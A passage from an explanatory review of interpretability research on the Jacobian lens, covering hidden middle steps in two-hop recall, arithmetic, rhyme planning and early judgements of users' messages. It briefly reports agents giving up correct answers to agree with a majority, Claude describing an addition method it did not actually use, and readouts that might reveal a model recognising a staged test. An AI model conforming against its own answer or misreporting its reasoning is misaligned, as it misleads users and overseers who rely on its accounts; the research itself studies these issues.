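| The remainder, with the concept's J-space strengths held at their original values | 6% |

The last row tests why swapping the remainder has any effect. Later layers might derive the new concept from the swapped remainder and write it into the J-space. Holding the J-space strengths fixed prevents this, and most of the effect disappears. But holding them at their original values also keeps the original concept in place at every layer, which favours the original answer. The comparison between 61% and 28% doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that the small readable part of the representation has a disproportionately large effect on the answer.

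The single-token vocabulary limits all of these tests. The model answers "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, but "Tchaikovsky" spans several tokens, and replacing the lens vector that represents the name's first token doesn't change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues got "German" by swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven with a different method that builds vectors for whole words. The Jacobian lens's success rate drops sharply as the name of the middle step gets longer.

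### An earlier route to the same result

Researchers at Anthropic had found unstated middle steps before the Jacobian lens existed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, built from 30 million features. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. For each prompt, the researchers could then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features strengthen or weaken which others on the way to the answer.

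In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The substitute only approximates the real model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing feature activity in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

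The graph also contained a shortcut to "Austin" alongside the two-step route. A lens readout wouldn't show the shortcut, since it lists concepts without the connections between them. But the lens is easier to apply to many prompts. Attribution graphs require a large trained dictionary of features, and Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Agreement between the two methods is reassuring because they find their directions in quite different ways, although the teams behind them overlap.

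### Readable in two places, used in one

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, provide a more independent check. They asked Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, the Dallas question and others like it. The model correctly answered 25 of 46 questions about American cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere, and they kept only those. At the city's token, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the state among its top five words from layer 7, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22.

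Their swap is stronger than the one above. It removes all of the old word and adds four times that amount of the new one, so (3, 0.5, 2) would become (0, 12.5, 2). They applied it to one token and one layer at a time.

| Edit to Gemma-3-4B-it | American cities | Other cities |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city token | 92% | 98% |
| The same, with logit-lens vectors | 38% | 25% |
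| Swap the city itself at the city token | 65% | 85% |
| Swap the state or country at the last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

Random edits never produced the expected capital. Swapping the state worked better than swapping the city, as expected if later computation uses the state. Swapping the state also worked about as often as replacing the whole activation at "Dallas" with the one from the Oakland prompt.

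The bottom row is the most useful for anyone reading a lens display. "Texas" also becomes readable at the last token, from layer 23, a few layers before "Austin". Swapping "Texas" for "California" there made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model works out the capital from the state at the city token, not from the second copy. A list of top words would show "Texas" in both places, so a reader could mistake the second copy for the middle step.

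For cities outside America, the capital became readable at the last token no later than the country in 77% of cases, as one would expect if the model had memorised which capital goes with which city. Yet swapping the country redirected the answer 98% of the time. The swap may be strong enough to redirect a model that would normally have recalled the capital directly from the city. If so, a successful swap shows that later layers can use the middle step, but is weaker evidence that they usually do.

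The choice of token may also explain some mixed results in *Silent Dissent* (2026), which studies AI agents that give up their own answer to agree with a majority. Pushing an agent's activations towards the middle step behind its original answer restored that answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, against 8% for an unrelated middle step. For Qwen 3.6 27B the figures were 19% and 9%, and for a Gemma and a Llama model the push had no effect. The researchers chose the best strength after seeing the results, so the positive findings are tentative. They also applied every push at the last token of the prompt, where the swap failed on Gemma-3-4B-it too. The missing effect in Gemma is therefore only weak evidence about whether the model uses the middle step at other tokens.

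Models also get many two-hop questions wrong even when they know both facts. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes some of these failures to the middle step not forming where the model needs it. Its experiments used 1,302 facts about who wrote which work, all of which Qwen2.5-7B could answer directly. The logit lens ranked the author in its top ten for 78% of them at the end of a phrase such as "was written by". In questions about where "the person who wrote" a work died, the author almost never appeared at the point where the model needed it, at any layer from 8 to 26. The logit lens often misses concepts in early and middle layers, so the model may still have represented the author there. But inserting the model's own representation of the author at layer 8 raised its accuracy on two-hop questions from 27% to 39%, which supports the paper's explanation but leaves most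 of the failures unexplained.

### One vector, many questions

If many parts of the model can read the same "France" value, a single edit to it should change the answers to many different questions about France. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts that name the country, such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". They made the same edit for each prompt, replacing the "France" value with "China", and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. This tests whether different computations share the same representation, as Nanda's argument about a common interface predicts. It does not test for a hidden middle step, because the prompts already name France.

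The full test covered four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), each with four questions and four items. Each question therefore had 12 ordered pairs of items to swap, for 192 swaps in total. The expected answer ranked first in 76 swaps (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the swap was made at double strength.

The average combines categories with very different success rates. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries, none of 48 for number words, and 34 of 96 for months and animals combined. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens vector, partly because the formula can transfer only as much of that concept as the lens vector picks up. In most failures the model kept its original answer, but the expected answer often moved up the ranking, so many of these swaps probably had the right effect but were too weak. The number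 words may have failed because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or because their lens vectors are poor.

Zahedi and colleagues found a similar pattern with different kinds of words. On Gemma-3-4B-it, swapping one country for another gave the right new capital in 73% of cases, but swapping one adjective for another almost never gave the right new antonym. Replacing the adjective's whole activation worked 80% of the time, so the activation did contain the necessary information. In early layers, the Jacobian lens ranked a country first or second at its own token, but an adjective only around 200th. Words with more dictionary senses ranked lower. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the averaging that defines the lens. A name has much the same effect in every context, while a word like "flat" has different effects depending on its sense, which partly cancel when averaged.

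### English words in a Chinese prompt

The hidden middle step can also be in a different language from the answer. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to Meta's Llama-2 models as they translated words such as the French "fleur" into Chinese. In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent had noticeable probability. The probability of the English "flower" then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last layers. Almost 90% of Llama-2's training text was in English.

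Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts in a space that lies closer to English words than to words of other languages. They don't conclude that the model translates into English and then starts again. Lindsey and colleagues reached a similar view of Claude 3.5 Haiku after asking it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the shared part of the circuit, 20 were active for all three prompts. These features had stronger direct connections to English output words, which would make English the default.

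When Gurnee and colleagues asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the middle layers contained the English words "big" and "bigger", and the model answered 大 ("big"). Swapping the English pair for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"). Nanda's team found that multilingual swaps also worked on Qwen 3.6 27B. But Nanda warns that a word and its translation probably have similar vectors, so swapping "big" may partly swap 大 as well. He also raises a concern similar to Bau Lab's, that the unembedding matrix may favour English words. The experiment is good evidence that the languages share a representation, but weaker evidence that this representation is English.

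### A rhyme chosen before the line

A planned rhyme is a middle step that the model does eventually write, but several words after it starts to affect the output. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The Jacobian lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the planned ending influenced what the model wrote before it.

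Lindsey and colleagues had found the same behaviour with attribution graphs. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "starving rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Editing these features at the line break changed the rhyme, but the same edit at other tokens had no effect. When the team inserted a planned word into 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, which could mean that the model doesn't always plan or that their features missed some plans. Nanda finds the change to the earlier word hard to explain without planning, even though his team's replication on Qwen failed.

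### The objection from related directions

The two-hop swaps have a simpler possible explanation. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might answer "Paris" without ever computing "France" as a middle step. "Champagne" could activate a general "Frenchness", "capital" could activate a general "is a capital city", and their sum could produce "Paris". Nanda considers this the main rival to the two-step account. On this view, swapping "France" for "China" works because the two vectors differ mainly in Frenchness and Chineseness, which is enough to change the answer from Paris to Beijing.

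A small example makes the rival's prediction precise. Let the four entries of an activation measure Frenchness, Chineseness, "is a country" and "is a capital":

| Word | Lens vector |
|---|---|
| France | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| China | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Paris | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Beijing | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

A swap moves an activation along the difference between two vectors. China minus France is (−1, 1, 0, 0), and so is Beijing minus Paris. Swapping the countries therefore turns the activation (2, 0, 0, 1), which encodes "French" and "capital", into (0, 2, 0, 1), and swapping the capitals gives the same result. If the rival account is right, swapping the middle step should have about the same effect as swapping the answer, at any depth.

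Gurnee and colleagues made this comparison on Sonnet 4.5 by applying both kinds of swap over different ranges of layers. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which would be around 11 layers in a 64-layer model. In the layers between, changing "spider" to "ant" worked considerably better than changing "8" to "6". A single shared direction would not easily explain this, and Nanda accepts it as strong evidence against the rival account.

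The timing evidence covers only the trials in which the swap succeeded. The late effect of swapping answers is also less certain evidence than the early effect of swapping middle steps. Some of the answers are numbers, and swaps of number words performed worst in the France-to-China test. If the lens vectors for some answers are poor in the middle layers, swapping those answers would appear to take effect late even if the model had already computed them.

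Readouts don't always follow the expected order either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) often found, for questions with up to four steps, that the final answer became decodable at the last token in the same layer as the middle steps did at the subject's token, or in an earlier one. For four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer appeared even before the first middle step. This compares different tokens, and a model can use a concept before a decoder can find it. But the result means that the order in which words become readable is poor evidence for the order of computation unless an intervention supports it.

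Nanda's own replication went against the two-step account. On Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the middle step changed the answer somewhat, but swapping the answer directly "turned out to strictly dominate". He suspects that his team's questions were too easy. The questions had to use facts that Qwen could chain without writing anything down, and many of these were pairs like France and Paris, for which the related-directions account may be correct. That would explain why the middle-step swap had no advantage, but not why the answer swap did better, since in the example the two swaps would tie. One possible reason is that the answer's vector also raises the answer's score directly in the last layers, where the middle step no longer matters.

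The two results are compatible if models use both methods, depending on the fact being recalled. The capitals Gemma appears to have memorised and the shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph also suggest a mixture. But the clearest evidence so far that the middle step comes first is from Claude, and the one direct attempt to reproduce it on Qwen failed.

A better test would use questions where the middle step has no fixed connection to the answer. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, designed one for networks whose parts communicate by sending messages. In one story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. One part of the network knows who has the football, and another knows where everyone is. The researchers take the first part's message from the second story, insert it into the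 first, and ask where the football is:

- "Room" means that the network ignored the message.
- "Kitchen" means that the message already contained the finished answer.
- "Hospital" means that the message said only "Bill", and the other part looked up where Bill is in the first story.

In an ordinary swap, the last two outcomes usually look the same. Beijing is the capital of China in every context, so a model that answers "Beijing" may have looked up China's capital or may have received "Beijing" along with "China". In a purpose-built language model with 6.9 million parameters, He and Wu got the equivalent of "hospital" in 97% of cases. They also found two models, identical except for their training data, that accuracy, ablation and an ordinary swap could not distinguish, even though one passed on finished answers and the other combined facts.

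One of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on Claude comes close to this design. The model was given a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. It then had to decide whether to repeat the last choice or switch, and reply with a single letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these concepts reversed the model's choice in both versions. The word "repeat" has no general resemblance to the letter A, so related directions are a poor explanation for this result, and Nanda says he has no good alternative to the two-step account. A version in which the last choice was B would be an even stricter test, because the same swap should then push the answer the opposite way.

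## The steps of a sum, in the order they are computed

The order of a model's steps is easier to check in arithmetic than in factual recall, because each step needs the result of the one before. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completes with 49. If the model follows the usual order, it adds 4 and 17 to get 21, doubles that to get 42, and then adds 7. Neither 21 nor 42 appears in the prompt or the answer.

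The Jacobian lens, applied at the last token of the prompt, showed how the ranks of 21, 42 and 49 changed from layer to layer. None of them ranked highly in roughly the first third of the model. All three then climbed together until about layer 71, where 21 reached first place. The number 42 did so near layer 79, and 49 only in the last few layers.

Because the numbers rise in rank together, their ranks below L71 are poor evidence of the order of the steps. Numbers probably have overlapping lens vectors, in which case any sign that the model is doing arithmetic would raise the ranks of all three. Their separation from L71 onwards is more informative, but it may be less sharp than it looks because only one sampled layer lies between L71 and L79. Nanda raises the same sampling problem but still finds the result compelling, because the three values appear in distinct bands of layers, in the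 predicted order.

### Patching with average differences

A number could top the readout at L71 without the model using it there. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues changed each value at one layer at a time, using vectors that they built without the lens. For the first sum, this method, mean-difference patching, works as follows:

1. Choose a replacement value, such as 30. Run the model on many prompts whose first sum is 30, and average the activations at a given layer to get μ₃₀.
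2. Do the same for prompts whose first sum is 21 to get μ₂₁.
3. Run the model on the original prompt and add the difference at that layer: h_new = h + (μ₃₀ − μ₂₁).

The prompts in each set differ in other ways, so averaging should leave little besides the value of the sum. If the model uses the patched value, it should answer 30 × 2 + 7 = 67. The researchers subtracted the score of 49 from the score of the answer implied by the patch. A result above zero means the model now scores the implied answer higher than 49.

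They repeated this at different layers, with many replacement values, for each of the three numbers.

| Value | Step | Where it reaches the top of the readout | Where patching it changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4 + 17 | around L71 | around L71 |
| 42 | 21 × 2 | around L79 | around L79 |
| 49 | 42 + 7 | last few layers | last few layers |

Patching 21 had no effect well below L71 or well above it. In lower layers, the averages for 30 and 21 probably differ very little, because the model hasn't done the addition yet. In higher layers, the part of the model that doubles the number has already read it.

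The lack of an effect in higher layers also indicates that the vector meant to change 21 to 30 does not directly change 42 to 60. It could have done both, because prompts with a larger first sum tend to have a larger product too. But then it would still work at L79, where patching the product itself works.

Nanda thinks the agreement between the two methods rules out many ways the lens result could be spurious. But the result, though detailed, covers one expression in one model, and it doesn't establish how often a model's arithmetic separates into steps this cleanly.

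### Doubling, tripling and the number 63

Gurnee and colleagues examined the same sum more closely in Sonnet 4.5 by building an attribution graph from lens vectors. At each layer and token, they split the activation into a few lens vectors and a remainder, and used derivatives to estimate how much each one contributed to those in the next layer. Unlike the earlier graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, this one needs no trained dictionary of features, and each lens vector is already labeled with a word.

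However, the graph is much less complete than the earlier ones. Most of the influence on the answer passes through the remainders, which have no labels. The decomposition can also pick a number close to the correct one while a value is still forming, so the researchers grouped "26" and "29" with 21. They used the graph as a source of hypotheses, which they tested with swaps over the upper half of the model's layers.

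At the multiplication step, the graph shows 42 receiving input from 21 and from the word "doubled". A "mult" concept traces back to the multiplication sign, but the 2 unexpectedly never appears as a lens vector of its own. The model seems to have combined "times" and "2" into a single operation before applying it. The link from "doubled" to 42 was fairly weak, so the evidence that it matters comes mainly from the swaps.

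| Swap in Sonnet 4.5 | Calculation it implies | New top answer |
|---|---|---|
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |

The last two swaps both insert 63, but the model adds 7 to it in one case and doubles it before adding 7 in the other. If a swap only pushed the model towards saying the new number, both answers would be 63. A swap changes an activation only to the extent that the activation contains the original value, so 63 enters the calculation where 21 or 42 would have been, and later layers operate on it as they would have on the original.

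These results also help answer the objection from related directions. Swapping 21 for 63 raises the model's answer by 84, from 49 to 133, as it would if a later layer doubled the new value. Suppose instead that number vectors were spaced so evenly that the step from 42 to 63 was the same as the step from 49 to 70. Swapping 42 for 63 would then turn the answer directly into 70, without a later layer adding anything, but swapping 21 for 63 should raise the answer by only 42, to 91.

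### The addition that leaves only a result

The first addition looks different, because 21 appears in the graph already computed. It receives some input from a "seventeen" concept and from the remainder at the token "17", but none from the 4. Swapping either 4 or 17 for another number had essentially no effect on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this addition happens outside the J-space. Timing may also help explain the result, because swaps in the upper half of the model would come too late if lower layers had already used the two numbers.

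The last addition is partly visible. The 7 never appears in the graph by name, but swapping it made the implied answer much more likely. That answer was still less likely than 49. Gurnee and colleagues suggest the model may have fused "+ 7" into one operation, as it did with "× 2". English has the word "doubled" for multiplying by 2 but no single word for adding 7, so the lens would have no vector for it.

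What happens inside an addition is clearer from the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. For "calc: 36+59=", Lindsey and colleagues found two paths running in parallel:

- **Rough size.** Features for "near 36" and "near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

Neither the rough estimate nor the last digit is enough alone, but if the estimate is good to within about five, 95 is the only number in range that ends in 5. The features that match pairs of inputs to results work like entries in a memorised addition table. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools (adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens), not the one in the graph.

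The model also uses the table entries for tasks other than plain sums. The feature for "6 + 9" was active in academic citations where a journal's volume number ended in 6 and the year before its founding ended in 9. The model used it to predict the year of publication. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 + 9" changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

The parallel paths are compatible with the ordered steps in Opus 4.5 because they belong to different parts of the calculation. Within one addition, the model can estimate the size of the sum and find its last digit at the same time. But the steps have to happen in order, since the model can't double 21 before it has computed 21. The lens can fail to show the parallel work and still show the number it produces.

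Gurnee and colleagues found a feature that seems to sit where the two paths meet. They applied the lens to what the feature reads and writes. The feature reads numbers that end in 5 and numbers whose last two digits are close to 95. It promotes numbers ending in 95 and suppresses nearby numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the result of an addition can be used in a later step. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting "9". Other features respond to the expression having another step, and when they are active, the same addition features also activate circuits that use 9 to reach 27. The 9 has a similar role to the 21 in the longer sum, but the two studies used different models, and neither traces both the parallel paths and the full sequence of steps in the same calculation.

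### Why number swaps might fail

The success with 21 and 42 is hard to reconcile with the France-to-China experiment, in which none of the 48 number-word swaps worked at normal strength. Gurnee and colleagues report that number words also had the lowest cosine similarity between the activation and the lens vector, so some failures are unsurprising. The low similarity could mean either that the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or that the lens vectors for number words are poor.

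Swaps worked for numbers the model had calculated (21 and 42) and failed for numbers that were already in the prompt (4, 17 and the number words). They also worked for a line length that the model had counted and had to report. The model may keep a number from the prompt in a form suited to its arithmetic circuits, and put only the results into a form close to the one it uses for output. The partial success with the 7 doesn't quite fit, and the experiments differed in other ways, so this hypothesis still needs testing.

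Research on open models suggests one possible form for this internal representation. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B have a separate circular code for each digit of a number. Each circle has ten positions, with 9 next to 0. Probes, small classifiers trained on activations, could recover the individual digits but not the exact value of the whole number. Moving a digit five places around its circle often changed the number as expected.

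Other studies find circles with several periods. A period of 2 records whether a number is odd or even, a period of 10 gives its last digit, and longer periods help with its rough size. The number 14 would then be represented by a position on each circle, and an intervention to change it to 15 has to shift all of these positions consistently.

An error pattern in a small Qwen model suggests that these parts can fail separately. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave several small models 16,991 multiplications. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. The model apparently computed parity more reliably than the digit itself. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models tested.

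One direction per number can be enough to read a number stored on circles. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes read results poorly, while circular and logistic probes did well in deeper layers. The logistic probes reached about 92% accuracy when the model was working through a written solution. In its usual form, a logistic probe learns a separate direction for each possible answer, much as a lens has one for each token. Changing the number may be harder, because the rest of the model might respond to parts of the code that don't change when the activation is moved along that number's direction.

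### The failed replication on Qwen

Nanda's team failed to reproduce the arithmetic results on Qwen 3.6 27B. They tested both whether the lens found the intermediate value and whether swapping it for another made the new correct answer more likely. Experimenter error is a plausible explanation, since the team had not spent much time improving its prompts.

Nanda's other suggestion, that Qwen is a weaker model, is less convincing on its own, because much smaller models show signs of intermediate values. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to Llama 3.2-3B as it solved expressions such as "2 + 3 * 3 =". In 2,799 (63.6%) of the 4,401 expressions the model answered correctly, the intermediate result became the top word at some layer between 16 and 27, always just after an MLP block.

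These expressions are easier than the ones Claude was given, and some of the matches may be accidental because the prompts use the digits 1 to 9. In "2 + 3 * 1", for example, the intermediate result is 3, which already appears in the prompt. The study also doesn't test whether changing the intermediate result changes the answer.

Stronger evidence comes from questions that don't look like sums. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. They located small subspaces that held the results of month questions and of ordinary sums, and copied their contents from one kind of prompt to the other at layer 18. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a month question made the model answer "February". Copying from a month question into a sum made the model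 answer with the total before its conversion to a month, or sometimes that total plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never with a month.

Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they gave different numbers when copied into a sum, so the model was still holding the total at that point and had not yet reduced it to a month. Feucht and colleagues also found 28 neurons at layer 18 that did the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore compute and use a number it never writes, although these results come from subspaces trained for the purpose, not from a lens.

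A third possible explanation is the way Qwen splits numbers. Bolton and colleagues note that Llama 3 has single tokens for whole numbers of up to three digits, while Qwen gives each digit its own token. Gurnee and colleagues' charts of addition features likewise use single tokens for numbers from 000 to 999. A Jacobian lens for Qwen would have vectors for "2" and "1" but none for "21". Nanda says of lenses in general, though not to explain the failed replication, that a model that splits numbers into digits may well have a direction for twenty-two that no single token matches.

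Splitting numbers into digits may also change the calculation. A model that writes 49 as "4" and then "9" needs only the first digit at the equals sign, and a rough estimate is often enough for that. It can work out the last digit in the next forward pass, so it might never represent a complete 21 or 42 at any one token.

The evidence on how much tokens matter is mixed. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that the choice of tokens determined whether periodic number codes formed in models trained from scratch on addition alone. But Levy and Geva found the same circular digit codes in two full language models that split numbers differently. A replication limited to single-digit intermediates, such as the 7 in "(3 + 4) * 2", would avoid the problem of missing vectors. If the lens still failed, the tokens would be a much weaker explanation.

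Some models may also not carry intermediate values from one part of the text to the next. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, studied Qwen2.5 models and Ouro, a looped model. One test used problems that define a in terms of b, and b as the sum or difference of two given digits. The model had to give a with no written working. Merin took two such problems and replaced the whole activation in one with that from the other, at every layer, at all five tokens between the equation for b and the token just before the answer. If the model were passing b along these tokens, the answer should have changed to match the new b. It did in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin patched the token of one of the original numbers.

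Merin also shows why a successful probe is weak evidence that a model has computed anything. Every token that Merin varied left a trace at the end of the prompt, including a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. In one test, probes read four random functions of two numbers with 99% to 100% accuracy, about as well as they read the sum. A probe that finds a sum may therefore be doing the addition itself. This casts doubt on another result from Llama 3.2-3B, where Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues' probes found the intermediate value right after the first layer, long before the logit lens did. The Jacobian lens is less open to this problem because it isn't trained on sums.

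Merin's patching test doesn't contradict the results from Claude. It covers only the tokens before the final one, while 21 and 42 appeared in Opus 4.5 at the final token. A Qwen model could gather the original numbers at the final token and compute both steps in its remaining layers, and the test would not detect this.

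## Judgements of a user's message before the reply begins

A model's reaction to a user's message is harder to check than its working on a sum, where each step has one correct value and researchers know in advance which number a readout should contain. No particular word has to appear in a readout of a reaction, and a message about an accident or a death already contains many words associated with danger or grief. If the readout includes "dangerous", the model may have assessed what the user did in a way that will shape its reply, or the message may simply mention things that often occur near that word. The same doubt arises when a readout suggests that a model has recognised a staged test or a planted instruction.

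### Two doses of the same drug

The painkiller example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* separates these explanations better than most because it compares two doses. In both versions, a user reports taking Tylenol and says "all my pain is gone", but the dose is a normal 1,000 mg in one and 8,000 mg in the other. At the word "is", the post-trained model's readout at L58 contained "safely", "safe" and "maximum" for the normal dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. The base model's readout contained "pain", "now" and "feels" for both.

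Both messages name the same medicine, so a loose link between medicines and danger can't explain the difference. The model has to combine the drug with the number. It might still do this by recall, associating "dangerous" with the whole phrase, if most of the text it has seen about 8,000 mg of Tylenol concerns overdoses.

A method that doesn't use a lens gives a similar result. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent emotions in Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, and subtracted the average over all the stories. They then tried an almost identical message, in which the user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. In the later layers, "terrified" was more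 active over the user's words when the dose was 8,000 mg. The early layers showed no clear difference, even at the digit that had changed, so the alarm seems to depend on the model combining the dose with its context. It also doesn't match the user's mood, which is cheerful in both versions.

Anthropic's summary of the work describes a test in which the "afraid" direction became more active, and the "calm" direction less active, as the dose rose. One memorised phrase would not produce a gradual response like this. But the researchers took the measurement immediately before the reply, so the test is weaker evidence about what happens while the model is still reading.

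The emotion study also suggests that much of the reply's tone is not settled early. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's mood should differ from the tone of the reply. In one, the user is sure that weeks of chest pain are nothing to worry about. Emotion measurements at a full stop near the end of the user's message correlated at 0.59 with those in the reply. At the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, the correlation was 0.87. Activity over the user's words tended to reflect the user's emotions, while activity over the Assistant's words tended to reflect the Assistant's. The alarm at the overdose is therefore not typical of these directions.

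### Bereavement, danger and a withheld answer

To test whether the pattern extends beyond one message, Gurnee and colleagues wrote three small sets of prompts, each meant to provoke a particular reaction that the prompts don't express.

| Set | Number of prompts | What the user does | Words counted as the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereavement | 9 | Mentions a recent death while asking something practical, such as how to preserve a relative's letters | sorry, loss, grief, sympathy |
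| Danger | 10 | Innocently describes something hazardous, such as sanding old paint without a respirator | danger, unsafe, warning, toxic |
| Withheld answer | 7 | Asks the model to think of an item in a category and not reveal it yet | the answer the model later gives |

At every token, the researchers recorded the median rank that any of the reaction words reached over the workspace layers. They then kept the best rank from the user's message and the best from the model's reply.

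In the reply, the reaction words reached the top of the readout in both models, as expected, since the two models wrote similar replies. In one bereavement example, both wrote "I'm sorry for your loss". While the models were still reading the user's message, the reaction words were already at or near the top in the post-trained model but ranked lower in the base model. In the danger and withheld-answer sets, they typically appeared in the base model's readout only once the reply began.

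Some of this could be association, which can put related words in a readout. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a list of animals beginning with "shark", the readout after "shark" already included "whale", "swimming" and "ocean". A message about a dead relative could bring up "grief" and "loss" in the same way. "Sorry" would be better evidence of a reaction, since it is a word someone would say in reply. But the score uses whichever of the four words ranks best, so it doesn't show whether that word was "sorry".

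Comparison with the base model helps to answer this objection. Both models learned associations from the same pretraining text, so if a mention of death were enough to bring up "grief", the word should rank about as highly in both. The comparison is not decisive, because post-training could create new associations, for example between overdoses and warnings. The base model might also hold an assessment in a form that the lens doesn't show. Its replies show that it can recognise a bereavement or a hazard by the time it responds.

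The choice of words is a separate problem. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer about the method, points out that a list containing "spider" looks convincing because the reader already knows the intended answer. A fixed list of reaction words leaves less room for this than free interpretation does, but the researchers still chose words they expected a considerate assistant to use. In the withheld-answer set, the word comes from the model's own answer, but that set tests whether the model makes a choice early, which isn't quite a judgement about the user. With seven to ten prompts in each set, the results can't establish how common any of these reactions are.

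This effect of post-training has a plausible explanation. At the word "is", a base model has to predict that something like "gone" comes next, so it makes sense for it to represent pain and feelings. A post-trained assistant doesn't have to write the user's half of the conversation, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it can therefore use its activity at the user's tokens to prepare the reply.

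Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on activations from the prompt alone. The probes could predict features of the whole reply, including its length, the model's answer to a multiple-choice question and its confidence in that answer. The prompt's activations therefore contain information about the reply, but this doesn't show whether they contain a plan. A probe can succeed without the model using the same information, as Merin found with random functions of two numbers.

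### A decision stored at a full stop

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to produce many false positives, and he recommends treating a striking readout as some evidence for a hypothesis that still needs testing. The safety and grief readouts still need to be tested by intervention, because Gurnee and colleagues did not swap or remove the reaction words in these prompts to see whether the reply changed.

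A direct test would replace "dangerous" with "safe" in the model's middle layers as it reads the overdose message, and make no edits during the reply. If the model then helped the user get more Tylenol, the early assessment would clearly affect the reply. Restricting the swap to the user's message matters because the same edit during the reply might just stop the model from writing the word "dangerous". If the swap didn't change the reply, that would not prove the early assessment was unused, because the model could have reassessed the dose when it started to reply.

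The best causal evidence for a stored decision comes from the repeat-or-switch task, in which the model must choose A or B after learning whether its last choice made it happy or sad. The strategy was readable at the full stop that ends the user's message. The top words there, by median over layers L38 to L79, included "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. The prompt names both strategies, so an association with its wording should have brought up both, but only the strategy that suited the outcome was strongly present.

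Swapping the strategies between the two versions reversed both choices, whereas a general push towards one letter would have changed only one. Nanda also sees no good reason for the model to represent "repeat" or "switch" at a full stop if it is only predicting the next token there.

This is strong evidence that the model uses the strategy, but weaker evidence about where the model reads it from. These swaps cover every token position, so the answer might depend on a copy of the strategy at a token after the full stop. Gemma's answer, for example, depended on "Texas" at the city's token and not on the copy at the end of the prompt. The result also comes from a single pair of prompts, and picking a letter is much simpler than deciding how to answer someone who has taken an overdose.

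A full stop is a sensible place to store a summary because it is the first point at which the whole sentence is available. It has little meaning of its own to represent, and processing it gives the model another run through all its layers. At later tokens, the model can then use one summary instead of going back over every word. Nanda calls this the summarisation token hypothesis.

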